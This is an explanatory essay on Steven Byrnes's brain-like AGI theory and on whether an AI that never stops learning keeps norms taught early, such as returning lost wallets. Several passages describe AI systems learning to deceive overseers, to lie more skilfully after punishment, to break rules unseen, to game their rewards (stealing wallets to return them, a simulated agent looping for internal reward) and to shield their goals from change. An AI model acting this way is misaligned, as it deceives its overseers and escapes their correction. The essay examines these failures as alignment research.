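# Would a brain-like AI that never stops learning keep the values it was taught early?

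## What does it mean for a machine that never stops learning to keep its early values?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do). It would learn as a human brain does, mostly from its own experience and guided by built-in rewards, and it would keep learning for as long as it ran. The idea in its present form comes largely from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety. His online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, first published in 2022 and substantially revised in 2026, explains how such a machine might work and why it might be dangerous.

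One danger is that a brain-like AGI could unlearn its early values over time. A child whose parents teach her to return a lost wallet, even when nobody saw her pick it up, has sixty or seventy years in which to learn otherwise. Engineers who taught an AGI the same rule would face a similar problem, because the learning that made the machine useful would continue after the lesson. Byrnes compares this to the problem of a president at the swearing-in, who sincerely wants to serve the people but has no airtight way to ensure that he or she will still want to after some years in office. The president can give an honest accountant all the bank passwords or arrange regular talks with a level-headed friend, but such measures help only a little. Similarly, an AI may be trying in good faith to act ethically today, then spend six months reading new books and having new ideas. Byrnes regards it as an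 open question whether it would still be trying to act ethically afterward.

### The parts of a brain-like AGI

In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, a post in the series that he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It "learns from scratch", which means that its outputs are noise early in life and become useful only through learning. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes mostly determine how it works. It runs reflexes and sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem, the most important of which is reward. Similar learning machinery can therefore produce very different animals. Byrnes admits that he is simplifying, but in his example a squirrel's cortex learns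 from rewards for burying nuts, while a human's learns from rewards for social standing.

Three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward, describe the same arrangement in a machine. The *reward function* is the built-in rule that scores events and the system's own thoughts as good or bad, like innate drives such as hunger. The *world model* is the learned store of concepts and predictions about how the world works. The *value function* is the learned estimate of how good a thought, plan or situation is, and the reward function keeps correcting it.

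Suppose a brain-like AGI finds a wallet in an empty street. On Byrnes's account, roughly, its learning part uses the world model to produce a thought, such as taking the cash and walking on. A large set of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, then scores the thought. In a human, one would predict a sweet taste and another tears. One predictor estimates how good the thought is overall, and this is the value function in the narrow sense. The steering part combines these scores with signals from its own simple senses to rate the thought. Sometimes it accepts the learned estimate, but at other times, such as when there is pain, it substitutes its own rating. A thought that is rated favourably stays in place long enough to guide action; otherwise it is cleared and another comes up, perhaps looking in the wallet for an address. Afterwards, each predictor shifts partway towards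 the signal it should have predicted, and to a first approximation the credit or blame goes to whatever thought was active at the time.

The steering part does all this without any concept of a wallet, an owner or a theft. A sympathetic outside account of the theory in the magazine Asterisk illustrates the difficulty with a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. He feels shame, yet nothing in the brainstem represents "colleague" or "scientist". Those concepts formed in the learning part, in neurons that evolution could not have specified in advance. Byrnes proposes that the Thought Assessors connect learned concepts to innate responses by learning to predict how the steering part will react.

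If this picture is right, the rule about wallets is stored only in parts of the machine that keep changing during use. The world model represents what the rule means, and the value function determines how strongly it motivates the machine. The reward function may stay as its programmers wrote it, but it contains nothing about wallets that could restore the rule if the learned parts lost it. It can protect the rule only indirectly, through more general drives that happen to favour returning things.

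A human child has such drives, but Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would lack them by default because intelligence does not require them. He thinks high-functioning sociopaths show this, since they understand the world well but lack some of the usual social instincts. Programmers could instead write a drive to increase a company's bank balance into the reward function. They could in principle write in something like human sympathy, but they would first need to understand how it operates, which nobody has worked out yet.

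### A disputed forecast

Byrnes expects others to build the machine he describes, and both that forecast and the neuroscience behind it have opponents. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces the 2026 revision, lists who accepts that the cortex learns from scratch and who does not. The likely supporters include the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, along with Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who have both tried to base AI on the cortex. The opponents include the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists, among them Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. This disagreement matters for the wallet example. If people are born with some concept of ownership or fairness, part of what looks like a learned norm did not come from learning, and learning might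 not easily remove it.

The theory is "far from validated in its details", according to the essay in Asterisk, but it has some support. In a 2023 study of the mouse brain, Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits Byrnes's division, in which a steering part full of species-specific instructions ought to be in those regions, though a brain that also had innate modules in the cortex could show the same pattern. Evidence from songbirds is closer to the mechanism. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes nearer to the remembered version. So it is at least biologically possible for a reward signal to depend on a standard learned from another animal.

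Byrnes also predicts that AGI will take this form, and argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to AGI. Many AI researchers disagree and think that a large enough language model needs neither lifelong learning nor a separate world model. The Asterisk essay concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models as a route to AGI, has proposed an architecture that overlaps substantially with the one Byrnes expects. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could take more or less time.

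### Learning that goes on during use

Continual learning is learning that continues while a system is in use and makes lasting changes to it. The usual contrast is with a model that a company trains and then freezes. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The weights don't change after release, and a conversation alters only the model's temporary activity, which disappears when the conversation ends.

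Byrnes illustrates the difference with a puzzle from economics. A system has learned that demand curves usually slope down, so higher prices mean fewer buyers. It then reads that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages, and works out a subtler view that fits both. If a language model meets the puzzle in training, its weights change and it can build on the new view from then on. If it meets the puzzle after release, it may reach the same view, but only within that conversation. A brain-like AGI would use the same algorithm in both cases, with the same lasting result. Byrnes remarks that a person without continual learning would have complete anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

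Existing AI systems already learn in limited ways after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper by researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and other institutions, distinguishes learning within a conversation and storing memories, both widely used, from changing the weights after release, which it describes as still under research. Brain-like AGI would be at the far end of this range, since every experience could change its knowledge and values together.

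Safety testing depends heavily on models staying frozen. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning, points out that many methods of evaluation and alignment (the effort to make an AI pursue what its makers intend) assume a single static base model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives an invented example in which evaluators check a programming assistant named CodeBot, find that it refuses to write malware, and approve it. The result remains valid as long as CodeBot stays frozen, but if it learns from its users, the program in use after six months of ordinary work is no longer the one that passed, even if no one has tampered with it.

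Copying a trained AI makes the problem harder. Byrnes expects companies to pay once for a long initial training and then run many copies, each of which would still need to learn its own job. If a thousand copies all began with the wallet rule, each could lose it through different experiences, so we would learn little about the rest by checking one.

### What it would take to keep a norm

A culturally learned norm is a standard of conduct, such as returning lost wallets, that someone acquires from other people through teaching, example, approval or text. An innate tendency to feel for others may make such a norm easier to learn, but the tendency is not itself a learned norm. Byrnes draws the same distinction when he warns against confusing the dictionary concept of altruism with the brain circuitry that sometimes makes people want to act altruistically.

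At forty, the child from the first example might still say that people should return lost wallets. This would show that she knows the rule, but she could know it without accepting it. If she found a wallet in a crowded shop, she might hand it in at the till, but so might someone who only wanted to look honest. Her parents hoped for something harder to observe, which is that she would still feel it was wrong to keep a full wallet she found on an empty street at night, and that this feeling would influence what she did.

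In the brain-like design, a system can do one of these things without the others because each has different requirements. The system needs only its world model to state the norm. To return the wallet in front of witnesses, it needs at least a value function that rates *being seen* to return it highly. To return it unobserved, it must value the returning itself, or some reward must respond to its thoughts as well as to other people's reactions. Byrnes believes that rewards in the human brain depend partly on thoughts, and he has proposed an innate drive, Approval Reward, that makes both real and imagined approval from others rewarding.

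Byrnes's clearest example of knowing about something without being moved by it is cocaine, which he has never taken. He is sure from reading that it would give him very intense feelings, but he is almost indifferent when he imagines it, because reading has barely changed the part of his brain that assigns value. A machine might start out motivated by human morality and lose that motivation, while still keeping an excellent description of morality and improving it every year.

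This makes the most important kind of persistence the hardest to check. Interviews can show what an AI knows and trials can show how it behaves when observed, but neither shows how it behaves unobserved. Byrnes argues that training has the same limitation, because people can punish an AI only for the lies they catch, and such punishment can teach it to lie more skilfully.

Value drift is a gradual change in what a person or system pursues, whether or not anyone would endorse the change. An adult who gradually sheds a childhood prejudice has drifted, and so has one who slides into fraud. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* makes a narrower claim, the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis": an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even when its makers select for alignment, if their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable. Its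 author grants that this will not always hold, and supports it with a thought experiment about an AI whose long-term memory changes its propensities. The thought experiment describes how drift could happen but does not measure it. *The alignment stability problem* asks whether readers are "stably aligned" themselves, and its author thinks he is but is not sure.

There is also an argument for expecting early values to last. The slides of the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) borrow the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web of beliefs, in which experience mostly disturbs the edges while logic and fundamental values sit near the centre, where many other beliefs support them. The slides suggest that neural networks may already learn in this layered way. It is unclear whether a norm about wallets would count as central, since many people would put it nearer the edge.

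### Three ways to lose the wallet rule

A brain-like AGI could lose the norm of returning lost wallets in at least three ways. Experience could stop rewarding the norm, if nobody thanks the machine for the wallets it returns and the few it keeps turn out to be useful. The machine's concepts could change, so that "owner" or "lost" no longer means what its teachers had in mind. Or learning about something unrelated, such as tax law, could overwrite the connections that stored the norm. Someone who saw the machine keep a wallet could not tell which of these had happened, and the remedy would depend on the cause. New rewards for honesty might repair a norm that had gone unrewarded, but they would do much less for a machine that no longer distinguished things with owners from things without.

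## How would a brain-like AI pick up norms from the people around it?

How long a machine keeps the rule about returning wallets depends partly on how it came to follow it. Today's language models get most of their good behaviour by copying human text. Byrnes argues that this would not work for a brain-like AGI, which could watch people return wallets all day and learn only that people do this. Psychologists have found some evidence that children come to value things in other ways, though little of it concerns moral norms.

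### Copying people and watching people

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes starts with imitative learning, which is training that turns observed behaviour directly into the system's own. A language model first learns, in a stage called pretraining, to predict the next piece of a text. It then writes by outputting its predictions. If people in the training text offer to return a lost wallet, the model becomes more likely to write the same offer in a similar context, without needing a motive.

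A brain also predicts what it is about to see and hear, but those predictions are not commands to the muscles. A girl who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but her brain has no simple way to turn that into movements of her own legs. Byrnes argues that people imitate each other only because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately always comes from reward. He points out that people imitate selectively. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person she admires does it, and less likely if a person she despises does.

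Byrnes uses invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation in pretraining. Before training, the model's chance of producing the proof might be 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. Pretraining might raise it to 0.1 per cent, feedback from human or AI raters to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. Pretraining would account for 47 of the roughly 49 tenfold improvements. Byrnes accepts that the later stages may become more important, and thinks we should worry more about deception if they do.

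A model that copies human writing picks up people's habits along with their skills. For example, people who act kindly in internet writing don't usually turn treacherous as soon as circumstances change, and the model copies that pattern too. A brain-like AGI would not pick up the pattern from reading, even if it had read all the same text.

Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, a man standing in a queue. An observer with no social drives learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts about what *is* the case give her no reason to join the queue unless she already likes ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's mind doesn't give her one either, since hunters also work out what an animal wants before they kill it. Most people, though, feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or decide that only losers queue at that window. They pick up some "ought"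 along with the facts. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which are so familiar that people mistake their effects for the natural result of watching others.

An AGI without such drives would see someone hand in a wallet and learn that owners are relieved and that people trust those who return things. It could use both facts. But Byrnes rejects the idea that an agent that cooperates in the 95 per cent of situations where it benefits from doing so will also cooperate in the other 5 per cent. A capable machine would learn to tell these situations apart, and it wouldn't benefit from returning a wallet it found in an empty street.

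### How approval could work in an empty street

Byrnes thinks that people follow norms largely because of a drive he calls Approval Reward. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, when two people are together and paying attention to each other, one person's brain produces a positive reward signal if the other seems pleased and a negative one if the other seems displeased. So if a mother beams when her child hands back a dropped purse, the child comes to like the idea of handing things back.

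So far, the child has a reason to return things only when her mother is there. She will be honest in an empty street only if a reward arrives when her mother is absent, but the steering part of her brain cannot detect an absent mother. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains this difficulty with a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for a spider that someone merely knows to be nearby. If only the value function generalised from the visible spider to the hidden one, the fear would not last. Closing one's eyes would stop the punishment, so the value function would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain also generalises before the reward signal goes out, with some learned predictors feeding into the reward function, so that merely thinking of the hidden spider triggers a real negative reward. The value function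 then keeps learning that the hidden spider is bad.

The same arrangement would let people influence the child even when they are absent. A predictor that learned to respond to the mother in the room also responds, more weakly, when the child thinks about her. The child finds the wallet, imagines what her mother would say, and immediately gets a small reward or punishment. Similarly, adults feel pleased when they realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, although nothing around them has changed. Byrnes suspects that most people trigger Approval Reward thousands of times a day, often without noticing. He thinks this is why they take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

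Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be *noticed* following rules, and to deceive her when that works better. The robot's reward depends on what its owner notices, whereas on this theory Approval Reward depends partly on a person's own thoughts, which other people can't see. Byrnes thinks the drive still has some effect when discovery is impossible, though perhaps very little.

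Sympathy Reward, which he attributes to the same brain circuit, makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. It also responds to thoughts, so imagining the owner's distress could give the finder a second reason to return the wallet. But she can end her discomfort without returning the wallet, by thinking about something else or coming to see the owner as an enemy.

Nobody has yet found the circuit this theory describes. Byrnes hypothesises that it lies in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Programmers trying to give an AGI such a drive would have little to build on, since almost every reinforcement learning system in the literature bases rewards on outward events, not the system's thoughts. Even a faithful copy of the drive might work differently in an AI, which would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society.

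### Whether a norm can become a goal in its own right

Approval Reward would explain norm-following by a drive that never switches off. Research on learning suggests another possibility, that someone can come to value a once-neutral thing for its own sake. The psychologist Rigoli reviews the evidence in *On the origin of the reward function* (2026). He distinguishes ends, which someone values in themselves, from means, which someone values only for what they lead to. Rigoli counts learned ends as part of the reward function, whereas Byrnes would put them in the value function because he treats the reward function as innate.

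The clearest evidence comes from rats. In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues repeatedly showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water. They then paired the sugar with a chemical that made the rats sick, so that it lost its appeal. When the rats were later given a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, they still pressed it, because they had come to value the cue itself and not only as a sign of sugar. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral thing gains value because it has regularly come before something good.

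A common formula for this kind of learning is the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

Here V is the value of the cue, R is the reward that follows it, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If the reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, V rises from 0 to 1, then to 1.9, then to 2.71, and gradually approaches 10. If the reward stops, the same formula brings V back down. The rule accounts for many findings about how animals learn to expect rewards, but Rigoli notes that researchers have rarely tested it on conditioned reinforcement.

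Learned value may depend less on the original reward the more steps separate the two. In a 1980 study, Rescorla taught animals that a visual cue meant food, and then that a tone meant the cue. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone. By analogy, a norm that a child learned for praise might outlast whatever first made praise attractive. The analogy is loose, since the experiment measured automatic responses to the tone, not whether the animals would work to hear it.

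People can set up such links for one another, as parents do when they give a child cake for passing an exam. Rigoli argues that people also adopt each other's ends more directly, which he calls imitative incentive learning. His best evidence is a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. At first, the children did no better at a task when a correct answer earned them a plastic disc. They then watched other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children were doing to get them. Afterwards, earning discs improved their performance on another task. They had never exchanged a disc for anything, so Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself.

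This looks like a counterexample to the story of Ahmed's queue, since the children saw others receive something and began to want it. But the children presumably had ordinary social drives, and Byrnes expects people with such drives to want what their peers want. The study doesn't show how a learner without those drives would have reacted. Rigoli also cites Albert Bandura's 1960s experiments, in which children who had watched an adult attack a doll later did the same in a setting with no obvious social reward. Byrnes could answer that imagined approval can motivate people even when no one is watching.

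A plastic disc is also much simpler than a rule about other people's property. Rigoli says that nobody has tested whether abstract ideas such as "being generous" can become ends through conditioned reinforcement, but he suggests that they might do so by generalisation. Someone who has learned to enjoy attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents might infer that she values respect for tradition, and then pursue it in new situations. Nobody has shown that telling people to pursue something is enough to make it an end either, since they may comply only to win approval.

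### Do children simply absorb their culture?

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2024), a psychologist at Oxford, argues that children build most of their capacity for norms from their culture, much as they learn to read. In her view, genes supply general learning abilities and a few adjustments, such as more attention to faces and voices and greater sensitivity to social rewards. Other people then teach children how to think about what is required or forbidden, and even how to feel guilt and shame. Many evolutionary theorists believe instead that we inherit mental machinery specialised for norms. An influential version, by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, includes one mechanism that detects local norms and another that stores them and motivates people to obey.

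Some of Heyes's evidence comes from brain studies in which people rate faces or music and then learn whether others agreed with them. Agreement activates the brain's reward system, and disagreement activates areas that process punishment. Other studies show that people readily treat what a group does as what its members should do. When experimenters told children aged 4 to 13 that a group listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some explained that this was "not allowed". These results support Heyes's claim that norms rely on ordinary learning, but Byrnes would also expect them from people with a drive for approval.

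Heyes's account of how obedience becomes lasting resembles Rigoli's. A Victorian child stands up when an adult enters the room and gets smiles and attention for it. With repetition, standing may become a habit that is hard to break. Alternatively, the feeling of standing up may itself become pleasant in that setting, because smiles have so often followed it, and the child then stands for its own sake. Heyes's account allows that people may uphold norms less well in private. In laboratory games, people pay to punish strangers who cheat others, but in studies of Western populations in more natural settings, they seldom do so when no one is watching. Heyes suspects that players in the games want to please or impress the experimenters.

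Heyes's work supports an obvious objection to Byrnes. Children absorb their culture by being immersed in it, without anyone installing a moral code, and a machine that lived among people for long enough might do the same. Much of the teaching is unintentional. Adults reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and emotional reactions, and Western parents talk about fairness while reading picture books with their children. If children can build norm psychology from such material with general learning abilities, a machine may not need a special moral module either.

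But immersion works on children who already care about other people. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek bonds with adults and help others spontaneously, and Heyes herself includes sensitivity to social rewards in the genetic inheritance. A machine without that sensitivity, raised in the same nursery, would hear the same remarks about fairness and learn what people say about it without coming to care about it. Byrnes's best human evidence for this is again the sociopath, but Heyes points to research showing that psychopaths are also worse at some kinds of general learning, so we cannot tell from them alone whether missing drives or poor learning stops them from picking up norms. Immersion also doesn't show how much of what children absorb comes from their parents, though twin studies provide some evidence on that.

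### A simulated caregiver

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses a computer simulation to show one way that social rewards could have a lasting effect. A learning agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square, and received a small penalty for each step forward. The only reward for reaching the green square came from a simulated caregiver, and it was much larger than the penalty. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver left, and an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square.

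A second agent had an extra part, a neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, this network supplied rewards in its place. The designers wrote the agent's total reward as

U = R<sub>e</sub> + P·R<sub>s</sub> + (1 − P)·R<sub>i</sub>

where R<sub>e</sub> is the reward from the environment, R<sub>s</sub> the caregiver's reward and R<sub>i</sub> the predicted one. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. The second agent went on reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, it could also use its internal rewards to learn its way around five.

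This resembles the step in Byrnes's theory from a mother in the room to an imagined mother, because predicted approval replaces real approval. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predictor on only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to earn internal reward by going round in loops. Its internal reward kept rising while it reached the green square less often. A child who only half understood her parents' idea of honesty might likewise become very good at something else that felt like honesty to her.

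The simulation is very different from a lifetime of learning. The internal predictor learned from the caregiver's rewards and then served as a fixed standard, and the designers decided when it would take over. The results show that a stored copy of someone's approval can sustain behaviour after that person leaves, but not whether the copy would survive in a machine that kept revising everything it had learned.

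### How long each kind of norm should last

If a machine returns wallets only to earn thanks or trust, it will do so only as long as its world model predicts that this will work. Even if the rewards stay the same, the norm can fail if the machine learns that a particular street has no cameras. The more it learns about the world, the more such exceptions it will find. Byrnes expects an AGI without Approval Reward to protect its goals, since a machine that wants to cure cancer next year has a reason to keep wanting it until then. But the goal it protected would be whatever the thanks and trust were for, and it could stop returning wallets whenever doing so no longer helped.

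Approval Reward would make the norm more likely to last. According to *Social drives 1*, a desire lasts only if it matches a real and persistent pattern in the reward function. Approval Reward supplies such a pattern, since every thought of an admired person's reaction trains the value function again. However, it rewards approval rather than the act of returning wallets. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. He also argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* that the drive does not particularly push people to keep their present values, because people whose friends admire a change in values will usually want to change too. On this account, a machine with Approval Reward would always follow somebody's norms, but it might replace its teachers' norms with those of people it meets later.

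A norm that has become rewarding in itself should survive the loss of the particular reward that taught it, just as the rats stayed interested in the cue after they lost interest in sugar. It is less clear how long the norm would survive without any reward at all. Byrnes expects a desire that no longer predicts reward to disappear quickly. Rigoli agrees that learned ends stop motivating behaviour after enough unrewarded experience, but thinks they may keep their value in other settings. He takes the stability of many adults' ethical values as a hint that ends learned early are hard to remove.

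Other people may also help keep such a norm in place. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) proposes that when a society changes, new rewards push people to change their values, while imitating those around them pulls them towards the old ones. It cites historians who argue that European peasants came to prize freedom after the Black Death gave them more bargaining power. If a machine could adopt people's ends, as the children with the discs seem to have done, it would probably keep the wallet rule longer among people who visibly cared about it.

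Its teachers would still find it hard to know which kind of norm they had given it. Rigoli and Lennon describe someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut. She may have come to like the haircut or may only want people to like her, and she looks the same either way. The rat experiment suggests a test, which is to make the payoff worthless and see whether the behaviour continues.

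## Does a learned norm last once the reward that taught it stops?

Engineers can praise a machine for returning wallets during training, but they can't keep doing so throughout its working life. Parents face a similar limit once a child leaves home. In a short post, *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that what parents teach mostly fades unless the child's innate rewards also support it. If a brain-like AGI learned this way, the norm of returning wallets would fade unless something in its reward function supported it. The argument is stronger for some norms than for others, and animal research suggests that a norm can fade from behaviour without disappearing.

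### Two stories about growing up

In the story Byrnes calls "RL with continuous learning" (RL is reinforcement learning), a girl growing up at home gradually settles into the thoughts and behaviour that her innate reward function favours around her parents. She settles into different thoughts and behaviour among friends, and her habits change again when she is an adult. In the rival story, "learn-then-get-stuck", she forms her habits of thought and behaviour in childhood and keeps them for life, whatever happens to her.

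Byrnes believes the continuous-learning account is mostly right about humans. He cites heredity studies, which suggest that parenting style can affect how children think and behave but that the effect fades as they grow up. He also points out that populations change their minds, as Americans did about gay marriage, and that a person can seem to have a different personality with her family than with her friends. This evidence shows that adults keep changing, but not that they change because a reward stopped. A person's norms may also stay the same when her personality seems to change, so someone who is louder with her friends than with her parents may return a lost wallet whichever group she is with.

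Byrnes allows some exceptions. Childhood phobias can last into adulthood, and regional accents certainly do, so the brain can hold on to early learning. He thinks it rarely does because a long life involves a lot of "shaking the jar". People move house, change jobs, fall in love and talk to new people, and so try many ways of living, at least a little. They eventually find the ones that suit them, including some that their parents had hidden or made unappealing.

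Byrnes also doubts that parents control the important rewards, even during childhood. If a boy enjoys defiant thoughts, each one rewards him, perhaps 3,000 times a day in Byrnes's illustration. His parents can't see those thoughts. They might praise him a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and he might not even enjoy the praise. An AGI's programmers would have more power than parents because they would write the reward function. But as long as nobody knows how to write a rule about wallets into that function, they would have to teach the rule as parents do and hope it lasted.

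### Thirty-five wallets

The Rescorla–Wagner rule is a model of Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, but it can also illustrate how quickly such a norm could fade. In a shorter notation, it is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is now the value of an act instead of a cue, and r and α are the reward and the learning rate as before. Byrnes thinks the brain uses temporal-difference learning or something similar, which also takes account of rewards that the learner expects later, but the simpler rule is enough for an illustration. The figures below are invented and don't describe any real system.

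Suppose that training has given returning a wallet a value of 1, that the learning rate is 0.05, and that the machine returns wallets as long as the value is above zero. Then the praise ends. Each return now costs a little time and effort, so the reward is −0.2. After n returns, the value is

V = −0.2 + 1.2 × 0.95<sup>n</sup>

The first unpraised return lowers the value from 1 to 0.94. The value falls to 0.52 after ten returns and 0.23 after twenty. After 35, it drops just below zero and the machine stops returning wallets. Firmer teaching would not help much, since if training had raised the value to 2 instead of 1, the machine would still have stopped after 47 returns.

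Now suppose the machine has something like Approval Reward, and imagining its teachers' approval is worth 0.5 each time. The total reward for returning a wallet is then 0.3. The value still falls, but it levels off at 0.3, and the machine goes on returning wallets indefinitely. So in the long run, how strongly the teachers instilled the norm matters less than whether the total remaining reward is positive.

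A ban works differently, because a machine that obeys it never receives the reward that would weaken it. Suppose the machine has learned a value of −1 for keeping a lost wallet, although keeping one would bring a reward of 0.3. If it never keeps one, the value stays at −1. If it breaks the ban at 1 per cent of its opportunities, through accident or curiosity, the value rises a little each time and passes zero after 29 breaches, or about 2,900 opportunities. A person who came across a lost wallet every week would take about 56 years to reach that point, but a machine that handled a hundred lost items a day in a railway station would take 29 days.

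A learned duty can fade while a related ban lasts, because the learner tests the duty every time it obeys but tests the ban only when it disobeys. In this example, after 35 unpraised returns, the machine would leave lost wallets on the pavement but still wouldn't take one. An inspector who checked only for theft would miss the change. Since the machine would no longer return wallets, it also wouldn't discover through its own actions that people had begun thanking finders again.

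### How a ban can weaken without being broken

Real learning is more complicated than the example, because a value function generalises from one act to similar ones. A machine that has never kept a wallet may have kept a dropped coin or an umbrella, and what it learned from those could affect how it values keeping a wallet. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), also by Byrnes, describes an AGI that starts by breaking rules in small ways it could plausibly deny. Nobody catches it and it benefits, so it gradually learns that breaking rules unseen is good in general.

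It may also be unclear which ban the machine has learned. Byrnes notes in *The technical alignment problem*, a post in the *Intro* series, that punishing a machine for lying can also teach it not to get caught lying. A machine that had learned only not to be seen keeping a wallet would have no reason to hesitate to keep one it found in an empty street.

Animals can lose a learned response without performing it. *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition Determines the Effectiveness of Different Extinction Protocols* (Goodman and Packard, 2015) describes a procedure called latent extinction. Researchers train a rat to run through a maze to reach food. They then put the rat directly where the food used to be and leave it there without food, and this alone typically weakens the learned response. By analogy, a machine might stop returning wallets after watching people return them and get no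 thanks.

On Byrnes's account, reading about contented thieves would have less effect. The machine would learn a fact, much as Byrnes did when he read about cocaine, but its dislike of keeping wallets would not change directly. The fact could still affect its decisions if the machine disliked keeping wallets partly because it expected thieves to get caught.

### What continual learning corrects

AI researchers worry about goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to the wrong behavior in new situations. For instance, a machine might have learned to hand lost property to whoever is standing nearest, because in training that was always the owner. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that this problem is much less important for a system that never stops learning. The first time the machine hands a wallet to the wrong person, the reward function responds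 and the value function changes, so the machine should do better next time.

Byrnes makes two exceptions. One is an action that the machine cannot undo, such as permanently editing its own reward function or building another AGI, because a correction afterwards comes too late. The other is what he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which an agent avoids a situation because it foresees that the experience would change what it wants. For example, Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he might come to want them, so his avoidance doesn't depend on finding smoking unpleasant.

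Deliberate incomplete exploration requires an agent to understand how it learns and to act on that understanding. The machine in the numerical example did not do this. It left wallets alone because it gave keeping them a low value, and it did not predict that keeping one would raise that value. Byrnes says such deliberate exploration limits can be good or bad for the programmers, depending on whether they like the desires the agent is shielding from change.

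Outside those exceptions, his argument suggests that further learning will correct mistakes, but also gives reason to worry about norms, because the reward function alone determines what counts as a mistake. A machine that gives a high value to handing wallets to the wrong person has overestimated the reward, and learning would lower that value. If nothing in its reward function responds to honesty, a machine that gives a high value to returning wallets when no one thanks it has also overestimated the reward. Learning would lower that value too, although the programmers would want to keep it.

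Rewarding honesty explicitly would help only if the reward function captured what the programmers meant. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that learning tends to fit a system's desires ever more closely to its reward function, including any errors in it. If the programmers rewarded the machine whenever an owner confirmed getting a wallet back, it might eventually learn to steal wallets in order to return them. The programmers couldn't avoid this problem by preventing the value function from changing at all, because it begins with random values and has to learn the norm through the same process.

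A commenter on the *Perils* post objects that people have come to feel strongly about ideas that their innate drives do not obviously support. The commenter argues that few people before the eighteenth century objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Utilitarianism, the view that we should promote the well-being of everyone affected by our actions, also does not seem to come naturally to people, yet some now feel its demands viscerally. The commenter thinks they learned these ideas from their culture, reasoned about them, and gradually absorbed them into their value functions.

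This is a serious objection to the claim that innate drives determine which norms can last. But it doesn't show that the new values would survive without any reward. Abolitionists and utilitarians usually have allies who admire them, and Byrnes could say this approval sustains their convictions. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to find people who kept such a conviction for decades while getting no approval for it, real or imagined.

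### Why imagined approval might not wear off

In the example of the 35 wallets, the norm lasted because the imagined approval stayed at 0.5. Why it stayed there needs an explanation, since people also have to learn whom to please and what pleases them. If a grown woman imagines her mother's approval every time she returns a wallet, and her mother is never there, one might expect her brain to learn that the approval isn't coming.

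Byrnes suggests in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the brain suspends this part of its learning when nobody else is around. He thinks the brainstem has simple built-in detectors for human faces, voices and touch, and that a learned model of what other people are like updates only while those detectors are responding. The rest of the time, the model's learning rate (α in the update rule) is zero, but it still reacts to *thoughts* of other people. So however many good deeds the woman did alone, the approval she imagines would stay the same.

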